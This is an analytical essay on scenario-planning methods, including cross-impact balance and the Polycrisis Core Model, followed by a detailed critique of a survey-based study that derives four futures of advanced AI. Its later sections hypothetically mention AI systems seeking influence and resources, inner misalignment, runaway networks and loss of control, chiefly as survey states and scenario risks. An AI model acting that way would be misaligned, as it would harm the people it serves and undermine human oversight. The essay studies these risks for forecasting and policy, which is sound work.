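The revised matrix also produces a cycle. Succession goes from C-F-W to V-S-W and then back to C-F-W. In the first step, fast progress leads to rivalry while cooperation slows progress, and in the second, both effects reverse. The cycle disappears if only the factor with the largest gap changes at each step, so here it results from the updating rule and is not a forecast that governments will alternate between rivalry and cooperation.

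### What adding scores assumes

CIB treats two influences of +1 as equal to one influence of +2. The scale is arbitrary, since Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores a factor receives by the same positive number does not change the results. But the influences on any one factor must share a scale. If an expert on geopolitics scores boldly and an expert on computer chips scores cautiously, geopolitics will appear to drive the pace of AI more than it should.

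Adding up pairwise scores can capture some effects that need two conditions at once. Suppose fast progress requires both rivalry and plentiful chips. Rivalry and plentiful chips could each give fast progress +1 and slow progress −1, while cooperation and scarce chips each give fast progress −2 and slow progress +2. Fast progress then has the higher sum only if both conditions hold. Weimer-Jehle builds such a matrix as part of a proof that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states. But a complicated system may need auxiliary factors, which could be hard for experts to score if they don't correspond to anything in the real world.

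### How morphological analysis differs

General morphological analysis (GMA) only removes scenarios that contain an incompatible pair of states. The example has twelve pairs of states from different factors, and each scenario contains three of them. If analysts decide that cooperation can't coexist with fast progress, GMA removes both C-F-K and C-F-W.

Applied strictly, this test would remove nothing here. Cooperation, for example, makes fast progress less likely but not impossible. To rule out any combinations, analysts would have to treat some unlikely pairs as incompatible. They might exclude any pair in which each state makes the other less likely, which rules out cooperation with fast progress, cooperation with concentration, rivalry with slow progress, and rivalry with wide diffusion. This leaves cooperation with slow progress and wide diffusion (C-S-W) and rivalry with fast progress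 and concentration (V-F-K), the same two combinations that CIB finds.

The pair test and CIB give different results once rivalry promotes open models. Rivalry now promotes wide diffusion, though wide diffusion still hinders rivalry. Because the two no longer hinder each other, the pair passes the test. Rivalry with concentration also passes, because concentration still promotes rivalry. The pair test leaves three scenarios, C-S-W, V-F-K and V-F-W, and does not distinguish between the last two. CIB selects V-F-W because it weighs the influences against each other.

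CIB can also make the opposite error and accept a combination that is impossible. If two states contradict each other by definition, a score of −3 may not rule out the pair, because two scores of +2 from other states outweigh it. Some CIB studies therefore add a list of forbidden pairs, which is in effect a morphological test.

GMA also keeps combinations that could exist but would not last. In the original example, CIB discards V-S-K, in which rivals guard their AI closely while progress is slow, because rivalry would soon speed up progress. This makes sense for studying where the world will settle, but it removes part of what someone worried about a dangerous transition would want to study.

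### Time, uncertainty and shocks

Standard CIB does not assign dates to its scenarios. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes a separate matrix for each period. The analyst finds the consistent scenario with the greatest weight in each period and links these scenarios into a chain. This is simpler than the earlier dynamic CIB, in which experts may have to build a new matrix whenever a factor crosses a threshold. But the method solves each period independently, and Zhao concedes that an extremely good scenario could come directly before an extremely bad one. A study of AI could show cooperation in 2030 and an arms race in 2035 with no explanation of the change. Zhao suggests adjusting the weights by hand or asking experts to vote on the scenarios, but either remedy brings back some of the discretion that the calculation was meant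 to limit.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) models Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. The model has fifteen factors with three states each, giving more than 14 million possible scenarios, and a language model playing five experts supplied the scores. Within each period, succession moves the scenario towards a stable one, which becomes the starting point for the next. Some factors, such as public acceptance, also change at random between periods, according to set probabilities.

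Each score in this model has a confidence rating from 1 to 5, which the program turns into a standard deviation, a measure of how far the score may vary. The standard deviation is 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least confident, and it rises 50% by 2050. The program uses these standard deviations to draw new scores and repeats the calculation 10,000 times.

In the small AI example, suppose the original judgement that rivalry concentrates AI, scored +2, had the lowest confidence rating, and that its score followed a bell curve while every other score stayed fixed. V-F-K would drop out only if the score fell below −1, which is two standard deviations away and would happen in about 2% of draws. The analyst then learns both that V-F-K is consistent and that only an unusually large error in this judgement would remove it.

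Ross and Ross also add two kinds of random shock. Structural shocks change the scores in the matrix to test whether a scenario depends on their exact values. Dynamic shocks change the impact sums during succession and partly persist into the next period, so they can switch a factor to a different state when the sums for its states are close. Another rule raises a score when two conditions coincide. For example, fast permitting strengthens the electricity grid more if public acceptance is also high.

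Ross uses the same German data but lets analysts use a different matrix for each imagined world. In another set of 500 runs, with uncertain scores and shocks, 2.8% ended in high emissions, compared with zero or close to zero in his other sets. An analysis with a single matrix and fixed scores could easily have missed this outcome.

None of these extensions removes the method's main limitation, which Ross and Ross acknowledge. CIB still looks for stable states, and random shocks only vary the experts' scores and sums. The method does not model a break after which the factors influence each other in new ways. Ross and Ross think modeling such a break would require fundamental changes to CIB.

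This limit is serious for AI because a fast takeoff might be such a break. Judgements about how governments influence AI companies may no longer apply once a system far more capable than people exists. Ross's alternative matrices could represent the world afterwards, but only if somebody had worked out beforehand what that world would be like. He also notes that his approach explores surprises only within the factors already on the list. According to Ross and Ross, even a consistent scenario may not make sense as a story, because states that each fit the scores can still be hard to explain together.

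### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied CIB to the whole world. Its Polycrisis Core Model represents how crises in global systems such as climate, food and politics feed one another. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) present the results of version 2.5, which extends to 2040, in *Polycrisis Core Model*. They built its matrix in spring 2025, after 18 months of preliminary work.

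The model has eleven factors: the economy, type of government, world order, inequality, conflict, energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology. Each has three to five states. World order, for example, can be fragmented, multipolar, divided into blocs, based on multilateral rules, or under strong global governance. The 45 states form 4.05 million scenarios and require 1,832 scores, whereas a morphological analysis of the same states would need half as many yes-or-no judgements. The institute's own team based the scores on data and published research.

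Weimer-Jehle uses a high score on the scale to mean a strong influence, but in the Polycrisis Core Model it means that the team is confident the influence exists. Adding up these scores therefore gives more weight to a weak but well-documented influence than to a powerful but doubtful one. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge.

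Eleven scenarios in version 2.5 are consistent. The team groups nine of them as "Illiberal Decline" and names the other two "Mad Max" and "Hope":

| | Consistent scenarios | Combined weight | Share of all scenarios | Total impact score | Consistency value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | 9 | 3,039,291 | 75% | 53 to 63 | 0 |
| Mad Max | 1 | 539,844 | 13% | 116 | 1 |
| Hope | 1 | 11,118 | 0.3% | 81 | 2 |

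The remaining 460,000 or so scenarios presumably end in cycles, since the team updated all the factors at once.

Illiberal Decline combines low growth with high inequality and some form of war, mostly under illiberal democracies. In Mad Max, states fail, the economy and food production collapse, and violence is widespread. Hope has strong democracies, a rules-based order, little violence, and breakthroughs in clean energy and farming, though the world still warms 2.5 to 4°C by 2100.

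The nine scenarios of Illiberal Decline fall into four families of nearly identical scenarios, which differ in only one factor. Two of them, for example, differ only in whether the world warms by 2.5 to 4°C or by more than 4°C. The support for each climate state comes entirely from the other ten factors, which are the same in both scenarios, so the two states must tie for the highest sum. Ties like this give all nine scenarios a consistency value of 0, whereas Hope, which has the smallest weight, has the largest margin. A change of one point in a single relevant score could remove any one of the nine, although a nearly identical scenario would often survive.

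Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that errors in the scores are generally unbiased and so should largely cancel out. That is plausible for random mistakes, but less so for assumptions that one small team shares. The researchers acknowledge that their values influence their judgements and say they are testing the model for bias.

The weights can change a lot between versions of the model. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) reports results under a new succession rule, which changes one factor at a time and excludes jumps between states that the team considers impossible. There are still eleven consistent scenarios, but Hope's weight is 51,733, nearly five times the earlier figure. The matrix must have changed as well, because Mad Max now relies mostly on fossil fuels, whereas in version 2.5 it had a shrinking low-carbon supply, and a new succession rule cannot change which scenarios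 are consistent. By August 2026, according to *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (Homer-Dixon, 2026), the model had ten consistent scenarios, and Hope's weight was about 67,000. A hopeful scenario appears in all three versions, so its existence is a more reliable finding than its weight.

The 2025 synopsis calls the consistent scenarios "the world's most probable futures", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. The weights count every starting combination equally, however strange, and most of these combinations look nothing like the present. The scenario that the model uses to describe today's world is itself inconsistent. In the August 2026 version, it is one of about 1.8 million scenarios that lead to a stable state called "Deterioration". The world can evidently be in an inconsistent state, and CIB doesn't indicate how long it could stay there. *Mapping Pathways Through the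 Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar by Homer-Dixon, describes succession as only "an analogue of time" and reports that he considers the model "somewhat crude".

AI is not one of the eleven factors. The closest is information technology, whose three states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. In version 2.5, Hope has a managed rollout and Mad Max a limited one. In Illiberal Decline, four of the nine scenarios, which carry almost 90% of the group's weight, have an unmanaged rollout. Managed rollout also appears in two scenarios with international war, so it isn't in itself a sign of a good future.

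These states describe how widely the technology spreads and whether anyone manages it, but not how capable it becomes or who controls it. A world where AI progress stalls and one with a fast takeoff could both count as "unmanaged rollout". The model therefore can't show whether rivalry speeds up AI, or what happens if one company or government gets far ahead. The project has also used AI as a tool. In August 2026, Homer-Dixon reported that Anthropic's Claude had filled in its own version of the matrix, and that 40% of its scores were identical to the team's.

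Researchers could add AI to the model. The Cascade Institute wants to create an open base model that other groups can modify, according to its project page, *Polycrisis Core Model*. One new factor with three states, such as the pace of AI progress, would require 270 more scores and triple the number of scenarios to about 12 million. A computer can easily handle that many, but it would be harder to judge how the pace of AI affects food, health, war and every other factor in 2040, and how each of them affects the pace of AI.

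## How did a survey of AI experts become four clusters of futures?

The Polycrisis Core Model leaves AI out, whereas Kilian and colleagues built their whole model around it. They posted the study online in November 2022, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023. They went from a survey to four futures in five steps:

1. They averaged the respondents' ratings of how likely each state was and how large an impact it would have.
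2. They combined the states into pairs, removed pairs that made no sense, and gave each remaining pair the average of its two states' ratings.
3. They calculated correlations between the ratings and drew the strongest ones as a network.
4. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups with similar ratings.
5. They wrote a description of a future for each group.

The respondents rated the states one at a time. They didn't assess whether two states could coexist, as in a morphological analysis, or how one state would change the chances of another, as in a cross-impact analysis. Everything the study reports about how states combine therefore comes from the later calculations and the researchers' judgement.

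### The factors and their states

Kilian and colleagues chose the factors by consulting specialists and reading research on AI. They arranged them in three groups:

| Group | Factor | States |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Capability | low; moderate; AI ecology; AGI |
| | Takeoff | slow; moderate uncontrolled; moderate competitive; fast |
| | Diffusion | decentralised; multipolar; centralised |
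| | Timeline | under 20 years; 20–40 years; over 40 years |
| | Accelerant | compute overhang; new insight; embodiment or new data |
| | Paradigm | current; new; hybrid |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race |
| | Main class of risk | misuse; failures; structural |
| | Main technical risk | goal alignment; influence-seeking; inner alignment |
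| Control measures | Safety techniques | current ones suffice; new ones needed; custom ones for each system |
| | Developer | coalition of states; country; institution; individual |
| | Region | US and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean |
| | International governance | weak; moderate; strong |
| | Corporate safety standards | decrease; moderate improvement; strengthen |

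AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system as capable as humans in every domain. In an AI ecology, many interacting systems reach that level together. A compute overhang occurs when a new algorithm suddenly makes far better use of existing computers. Inner alignment is the problem that a trained system may pursue a goal that only resembles the one its developers trained it on.

The table has 46 states, which fits the study's total of 15,116,544 scenarios, but Kilian and colleagues give the number as 47 in most of the paper and as 42 in two places. An earlier call for respondents, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, describes a model with 13 factors and 43 states, so some of the inconsistency may come from older drafts.

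### Who answered, and what they read

Kilian ran the survey as a graduate student, and in one version, *Scenario Mapping*, he told respondents that it was for his master's thesis. The team approached universities, AI companies, and organisations that study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They also recruited at conferences and on internet forums. In an April 2022 forum post, *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian asked the whole community for help and told readers to skip any question they were unsure about. The survey ended with two questions about respondents' familiarity with the field, so that the researchers could tell experts from enthusiasts.

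The team received 79 surveys for likelihood but only 42 for impact. Kilian and colleagues think many experts found the impact questions too speculative. Another reason is that the survey came in two versions. According to a forum comment by Kilian, the long version covered both ratings and the short one covered only likelihood. A state's two scores therefore come from groups of different sizes, and the people who judged impact may have differed from those who didn't.

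Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample. People who read AI safety forums are also more likely than other AI researchers to worry about systems that seek power, which could raise the scores for those states.

The wording varied too. One form, *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, defines "very unlikely" as a 5–20% chance near the top but as 0–10% further down. It gives a time frame of 2030 to 2100, while *Scenario Mapping* gives 2045 to 2100. The form's middle timeline is 20 to 40 years, but the accompanying list of definitions, *Definitions for Conditions*, gives 20 to 50. If the averages pool answers from several versions, they mix answers to slightly different questions.

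The form also required respondents to assume that AI can reach "radically transformative abilities this century" and can repeatedly improve itself. A likelihood of 0.45 for a fast takeoff is therefore, at best, an estimate of the chance of one if AI can already improve itself repeatedly, which is the ability that is supposed to cause fast takeoffs. It is not an estimate of the overall chance.

Impact was even harder to rate, because the survey's spreadsheet version and the forum post, both called *AI Alternative Futures*, use scales that run in opposite directions. The spreadsheet's scale runs from greatly increasing security to greatly decreasing it, while the post's runs from increasing risk to decreasing it. Someone who thought an arms race would be dangerous would have to choose opposite ends of the two scales. The published scores are high for a fast takeoff and low for a slow one, so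 most respondents probably read the scale as Kilian intended. Anyone who read it the other way round would have pulled the averages towards the middle.

At the time, Kilian told a reader that the survey was "rather ambiguous" and that he was learning a great deal about what not to do with surveys. He also said it was hard to do such a project in six months.

### The scores

Kilian and colleagues report each average on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the scores for the states that matter most to the results:

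| State | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Influence-seeking | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Arrival in under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Centralised diffusion | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| AGI | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Moderate uncontrolled takeoff | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Arrival in 20–40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Multipolar diffusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Moderate competitive takeoff | 0.50 | 0.55 |
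| Decentralised diffusion | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Arrival in over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The arms race and influence-seeking stand out because respondents rated both as likely and high in impact. Kilian and colleagues hadn't expected influence-seeking to score so high on likelihood. They had expected a higher likelihood score for a fast takeoff, the standard picture of AI danger in the earlier writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They take the lower score for a fast takeoff, along with the low score for centralised diffusion, as a sign that researchers were moving away from the idea of one system suddenly leaping ahead of all others.

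Some of the impact scores partly follow from the definitions. The appendix defines influence-seeking as the state in which AI systems' acquisition of resources is the most widespread and dangerous concern, with a high potential for losing control. Anyone who accepted that definition would find it hard to rate the impact of influence-seeking as low. The definition of an arms race likewise includes a higher chance of conflict.

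Small differences between the scores mean little. If individual ratings typically lie 0.25 from the average, the margin of error would be about 0.06 for likelihood and 0.08 for impact, before allowing for any bias in who replied. The 20–40 year timeline leads the other two by much more than that, but the gap between an early arrival (0.42) and a late one (0.43) is smaller than the margin of error.

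The likelihoods also can't be probabilities, because those of rival states add up to more than 1:

| Factor | Likelihoods | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 0.42 + 0.66 + 0.43 | 1.51 |
| Diffusion | 0.49 + 0.66 + 0.38 | 1.53 |
| Takeoff | 0.33 + 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.45 | 1.88 |

Overlap between the states may partly explain the diffusion result. The form told respondents that many states overlap, and a few companies could hold the best systems while slightly weaker ones circulate freely. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the arrival dates. The appendix defines the periods loosely, so the middle one overlaps with the early one from 2035 to 2040 and with the late one from about 2062 to 2070. But for these overlaps to explain a sum of 1.51, respondents would have to believe there was at least a 51% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in one of those two windows.

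A simpler explanation is that people tend to choose the middle of a scale when they are unsure. A respondent with no idea when AI will arrive could tick "even chance" for all three periods, which would add up to 1.5. The same answer for all four takeoff states would add up to 2. The actual sums are close to these figures, so the scores may largely reflect this tendency.

Dividing each timeline score by 1.51 makes them add up to 1. The chance of arrival in 20–40 years then falls from 66% to 44%, with about 28% for each of the other periods. The order stays the same, but the 20–40 year period no longer has a majority. This correction still assumes that high-level machine intelligence is certain to arrive eventually.

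### From states to pairs

In one example, Kilian and colleagues pair AGI, which has a likelihood of 0.51, with a moderate competitive takeoff, which has a likelihood of 0.55, and score the pair at the average, 0.53.

If these numbers are probabilities, that result is impossible, because the chance of both can't exceed the 0.51 for AGI alone. The joint probability could be as low as 0.06, and it would be 0.28 if the two were independent. The rule overstates the joint probability of every pair whose likelihoods differ, because the average of two different numbers is always higher than the smaller one.

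Averaging also removes any interaction between the two impacts. A fast takeoff scores 0.88 and an arms race 0.86, so the pair scores 0.87. Adding an arms race to a fast takeoff therefore makes the future look slightly less serious. Most people who worry about either one would expect the combination to be worse, since governments in a race would have less time and inclination to be careful. Such interactions are the main reason to study factors together.

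In *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, Kilian notes that the model could use conditional probabilities instead of averages. But collecting them would have been a lot of work. Rating 46 states for likelihood and impact takes 92 answers, which a volunteer can give in about ten minutes. Judging whether each pair of states from different factors is compatible takes 981 answers, and scoring the influence in both directions takes 1,962, or almost five and a half hours at ten seconds an answer.

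Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 pairs of states after removing duplicates and inconsistent combinations, but the study's 46 states can form only 1,035 pairs. Excluding the 54 pairs that combine two states of the same factor, such as a slow and a fast takeoff, leaves 981.

One possible explanation is that the calculations included a fifteenth factor. The survey form and the paper's appendix both define three types of superintelligence: an internet that becomes intelligent, millions of independent agents spread across connected devices, and many narrow AI systems merging into one. Adding these three states gives 49 states and 1,119 pairs from different factors, one short of the reported 1,120. Three items labelled "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, also appear in the paper's network results, although they are missing from its table of scores. This is still a conjecture, and the 1,120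 could instead be 560 pairs counted once in each direction, although that would seem inconsistent with the claim that duplicates were removed.

If the conjecture is right, all 1,119 possible pairs passed the consistency check, so the check hardly did anything. Kilian had originally planned to assess the consistency of each pair, but the paper's only example of an inconsistency is a parameter paired with itself. A real check would at least have removed the pair of low capability, defined as AI staying roughly as capable as it was in 2022, and fast takeoff, defined as AI becoming superintelligent within days.

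### What the correlations measure

A correlation coefficient shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is +1 if they do so perfectly, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. Kilian and colleagues report some remarkably strong correlations between factors:

| Factors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Main class of risk and main technical risk | 0.994 |
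| Race dynamics and developer | 0.993 |
| Timeline and developer | 0.993 |
| Race dynamics and safety techniques | 0.991 |
| Capability and governance | −0.70 |
| Main class of risk and governance | −0.76 |
| Accelerant and international governance | −0.90 |

The researchers averaged the scores of each factor's states to get a single number per factor. This removes most of the information. Suppose one person rates a fast takeoff at 0.9 and a slow one at 0.1, while another does the reverse. They disagree completely about takeoff, but both have an average of 0.5. A correlation of 0.993 between timeline and developer therefore can't show that an early arrival goes with a particular kind of developer, because the averages don't distinguish one timeline or developer from another.

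Kilian and colleagues also never state what the correlations were calculated over. The natural choice would be individual respondents. The factor averages would then mostly reflect how freely each person used words like "likely", and someone who used them freely for timelines would probably do so for developers too. This would explain the positive correlations the study reports between most of the factors, but not the strongly negative ones, and values above 0.99 would still be surprising for ratings on a five-step scale.

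Another possibility is that the correlations come from grouped answers. One chart in the paper groups responses into bins of ten, and 42 impact surveys would fill only four bins. With so few points, strong correlations easily appear by chance. If two unrelated factors have normally distributed scores, four points will give a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 10% of the time. Fourteen factors form 91 pairs, so about nine would look almost perfectly related even if none were. Without the raw data, there is no way to tell which explanation is right, and the factor correlations can't support any conclusion about AI.

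The correlations between single states are easier to interpret. For example, a fast takeoff has a strong negative correlation with arrival in over 40 years. If the calculation used individual respondents, those who considered a fast takeoff likely tended to consider a late arrival unlikely, which is a plausible and useful finding about how people's views on AI fit together.

A correlation between experts' ratings of two states doesn't show that one state brings about the other. If one expert gives both an arms race and rapid progress a 90% chance, and a second gives both a 10% chance, their ratings correlate perfectly, even if each believes the two are unrelated. Conversely, if every expert were convinced that arms races drive progress, but all gave the same two likelihoods, the ratings would show no correlation because they wouldn't vary between experts.

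Such ratings are still useful to an outsider. If a planner considers the two experts equally likely to be right, the planner should put the chance of both developments at 41%, the average of 81% and 1%, rather than the 25% that two independent even chances would give. Learning that an arms race had begun would make the first expert more credible, and so make rapid progress more likely too. But a treaty that stopped the race would not slow progress, because both experts agree that there is no causal link between the two.

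Kilian and colleagues sometimes suggest that a change in one state, such as a compute overhang, could influence another, such as AGI. The correlations aren't evidence for this, and they have no direction, though it may well be true. In the April post, Kilian listed working out possible directions of influence as a next step.

### Two communities

The team then turned the correlations between states into a network, with each state as a point and each strong correlation as a line. They looked for communities, which are groups of points with many lines inside the group and few lines to the rest. Their algorithm starts with small groups and keeps merging the two whose merger most improves this separation, until no merger helps. It found two communities:

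| First community | Second community |
|---|---|
| fast takeoff | cooperation |
| centralised diffusion | multipolar and decentralised diffusion |
| arrival in under 20 years | arrival in over 40 years |
| arms race | moderate and strong governance |
| weak governance, falling safety standards | improving safety standards |
| influence-seeking | moderate capability |
| current paradigm, compute overhang | new and hybrid paradigms, new insight |
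| developed in Asia-Pacific | developed in the US or Western Europe |

These are only some of the states in each community. AI's arrival is sudden, secretive and dangerous in the first, and slower and better governed in the second. When the researchers drew only correlations above 0.6, four states linked the two main clusters: AI failures, goal alignment, inner alignment and arrival in 20–40 years. Kilian and colleagues consider this natural because these risks are central to AI safety and many respondents favoured that timeline.

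The communities look more like two schools of opinion than two causal systems. For example, the mostly Western respondents associated the dangerous future with Asia and the safer one with their own countries, which could reflect distrust of a rival as much as insight into how AI develops.

The arms race is in the same community as development by a private or academic institution, while development by a country is grouped with cooperation. A matrix of causal judgements would probably have linked these states the other way round, because in the study's definition of an arms race, governments take control of research and use companies as an arm of military power.

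Even so, this part of the study comes closest to addressing which states belong together. The clustering started from the averaged scores of the pairs. If it had started from the two communities, the futures would at least have reflected combinations that respondents tended to believe in.

### Why clusters of scores are not scenarios

K-means, the clustering algorithm, treats each pair as a point on a chart, with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres on the chart. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

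K-means produces as many clusters as the user specifies, and Kilian and colleagues chose four. They say a user could instead choose as many as ten for fine detail or as few as two for broad narratives.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm puts pairs together because their scores are close, whether or not they could occur in the same future. The published scores for takeoff and diffusion show how this works:

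| Pair | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, decentralised diffusion | 0.640 | 0.470 |
| Moderate competitive takeoff, centralised diffusion | 0.625 | 0.465 |
| Fast takeoff, centralised diffusion | 0.815 | 0.415 |

The first two pairs are at almost the same point on the chart, so k-means would very probably put them in the same cluster. But they contradict each other on both factors, because no single future can have a takeoff that is both fast and moderate, or AI that is both freely available and confined to one laboratory. The third pair shares a state with each of the first two, yet it is more than ten times as far from either of them as they are from each other.

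The pairs add no new information, despite their large number, because anyone can calculate them all from the two scores of each state. The clusters therefore mostly sort the states by how high respondents scored them. Kilian and colleagues describe them similarly, as four groupings that run from the lowest scores to the highest.

A scenario needs one state for every factor, but a cluster is only a set of pairs. Each state appears in more than forty pairs, which can fall into different clusters, so the researchers matched the states to the four clusters according to their highest scores. They then wrote the narratives, drawing on existing ideas about AI. The third future, for instance, closely follows *Comprehensive AI Services*, Eric Drexler's account of how many specialised systems could together do the work of a single general one. The researchers did not test whether the fourteen states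 of a finished future support one another, which CIB does test, and they did not evaluate any of the 15 million complete scenarios.

Kilian and colleagues point out that the pairing of fierce competition with fairly good safety standards is unusual. It is probably a product of this process, because grouping states by score will sometimes combine states that writers normally keep apart. The pairing may still be worth thinking about, since competing governments could have reasons to insist on safe AI. But respondents never rated the combination, so the survey provides no evidence that they considered it plausible.

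### Rankings or forecasts?

Kilian would answer many of these objections by saying that the scores were never meant to be probabilities. He told respondents repeatedly that the project was "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics", and asked them to think in terms of plausibility. The ratings were supposed to place each state on a continuum from unlikely to likely and from harmless to dangerous, like the four-quadrant risk matrices that companies use. The researchers could then explore combinations that other writers had missed.

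This is a good answer to the complaint about sums above 1, because three rankings need not add up to 1, and a person can sensibly call two rival outcomes "likely" if the word only means that both deserve attention. It also fits the purpose, since a planner who wants to avoid surprises needs a varied set of futures more than an exact probability for each.

A ranking works less well for the averages and the clusters. K-means measures distances, so it requires numbers that show how much more likely one state is than another, and a ranking doesn't provide them. The result also depends on the number used for each word. The midpoint of "likely" is 70% on one of the survey's scales and about 75% on the other.

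Kilian and colleagues don't consistently treat the scores as mere rankings either. They describe the score for arrival in 20–40 years as "almost 70 percent probability", compare their timelines with those of earlier forecasting surveys, and conclude that expectations of powerful AI have risen. Rankings can't support these comparisons, and if the scores are forecasts, they have to obey the rules of probability.

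The broad order of the scores holds under either reading. Respondents in this group found multipolar diffusion more plausible than control by a single laboratory, and considered an arms race both plausible and dangerous. The study is a reasonable source for those findings, but not for a 45% chance of a fast takeoff or the claim that experts identified four futures.

### Morphological analysis or cross-impact analysis?

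The study's two labels each describe a different part of it. Kilian and colleagues chose the label general morphological analysis (GMA), an approach developed by the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky. The label fits how they set up the problem, as a grid of factors and states. It fits the later steps less well, because GMA depends on judgements about which pairs of states are incompatible. They took their clustering from a framework by David Blauvelt and two co-authors.

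GMA usually relies on a small group of experts who make those judgements together. Kilian and colleagues used a survey instead because they thought a single group would be too narrow when experts disagree so widely on the subject. That is a sound reason, but as a result they collected more opinions about single states and none about pairs.

The cross-impact label that Koessler and Schuett gave the study fits its aims. Kilian and colleagues cared about interdependence, used expert ratings, and devoted much of the paper to correlations and networks. But their survey didn't collect conditional likelihoods, which Koessler and Schuett consider part of the method. The study also correlates people's ratings rather than the events Koessler and Schuett have in mind.

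A more exact description would be a risk matrix with fourteen factors, which the researchers used to write scenarios. Kilian himself compared it to a risk matrix when he recruited respondents. Under that description, the four futures have roughly the same standing as scenarios that a well-read team wrote after polling its colleagues, and readers should judge them by whether each one makes sense and draws attention to neglected risks.

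## What are the four futures, and what risks does each carry?

Kilian and colleagues named their four futures Balancing Act, Accelerating Change, Shadow Intelligent Networks and Emergence. The table lists the main states of each future and the study's ratings of its impact and likelihood. As a check on those ratings, the last two rows show the average of the respondents' scores for the six states from capability to region.

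| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | low | moderate | AI ecology | AGI |
| Takeoff | slow | moderate competitive | unexpected | fast |
| Arrival | after about 2062 | about 2042–2062 | about 2042–2062 | before 2042 |
| Diffusion | decentralised | multipolar | decentralised, though also called multipolar | centralised |
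| Race dynamics | isolation | monopolisation | monopolisation | arms race |
| Region | US or Europe | the West | the West | East or South Asia |
| Trigger | new paradigm | embodiment | new insight | compute overhang |
| Main risk | misuse, especially cyber-attacks | structural | misaligned goals, runaway networks | system failure, inner misalignment, power-seeking |
| Stated impact | low to moderate | between Balancing Act and Emergence | low | very high |
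| Stated likelihood | low to moderate | among the more plausible | moderate, or somewhat to very likely | somewhat unlikely |
| Average impact score | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Average likelihood score | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

For Shadow Intelligent Networks, the averages assume decentralised diffusion and a moderate uncontrolled takeoff, the closest match to "unexpected".

The likelihood scores don't support Kilian and colleagues' claim that Emergence is less likely than the other three futures. Balancing Act has about the same average score because it includes two of the states that respondents found least likely, low capability (0.27) and a slow takeoff (0.33). Emergence includes an arms race, which respondents thought more likely than any other state of race dynamics. These averages aren't probabilities, but the study's ranking also comes from averaged scores. The impact scores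 do support the study's claim that Emergence is by far the most dangerous.

### Balancing Act

After the COVID-19 pandemic, countries retreat from globalisation and protect their own industries. Big technology companies lose their global lead and cut back on basic research, so AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022. International cooperation declines, and rising tensions cause sporadic conflicts with increasingly complex cyber-attacks. Online communities of researchers explore other approaches, such as quantum machine learning. An individual or small group finds one that could lead to advanced AI, but only after about 2062.

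Kilian and colleagues argue that protectionism reduces cooperation, which raises tensions and leads to conflict. The two sides then use AI to attack each other's computers. The paper cites research only for this last step, on how AI could help attackers work faster and spread disinformation. It cites none for the claim that protectionism slows AI down. Protectionism could instead speed AI up, because a government that can't rely on foreign technology has a reason to fund its own. Kilian and colleagues also describe the race between countries as stabilising while conflict increases, without explaining how both could happen.

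The low impact rating makes sense for the decades before 2062, when attackers have only modest tools. But Balancing Act leads to a discovery that individuals can make and that spreads openly. By the study's definition, such decentralised diffusion brings "inordinate power to citizens", so misuse would become most dangerous at about the point where the scenario's description ends.

### Accelerating Change

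In this future, companies and governments expect rapid progress in AI and compete for it. The main trigger is embodiment, meaning AI that learns by acting through a real or simulated body, or from a new kind of data. Technology giants take control of whole industries, and power passes from states to companies. The most extreme outcome, by the study's definition of monopolisation, is companies that no government can control.

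The harm comes from change outpacing institutions. As officials, businesses and the public hand more decisions to AI, they gradually lose the habit of deciding for themselves. Military escalation also becomes more likely, because countries are less certain how a conflict would unfold.

Kilian and colleagues make a reasonable case that people delegate too much to AI. They point to social media, where recommendations influence what people buy and believe, and to financial trading, where people stop questioning algorithms that have worked well. Besides the 2010 market crash, they cite one in 2016, when the pound lost 8% of its value within minutes. They also assert that power is moving from states to companies, but they don't support this claim, and these examples don't show it. They don't explain why corporate power would weaken human judgement, since a government department could delegate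 just as much to AI.

The study also describes the takeoff in Accelerating Change inconsistently, as uncontrolled in a summary of the four futures but competitive in the full description. By the study's definitions, a competitive takeoff includes some control efforts planned by governments and companies, while an uncontrolled one takes society by surprise. Accelerating Change seems to combine the better governance of a competitive takeoff with the harm of an uncontrolled one.

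Governance and safety standards improve in this future despite the rivalry, possibly because a few dominant companies could agree on standards more easily than hundreds of small ones. But the study itself defines falling standards as a result of economic competition, and Koessler and Schuett call competition a particularly important source of risk when it leads AI companies to cut corners on safety.

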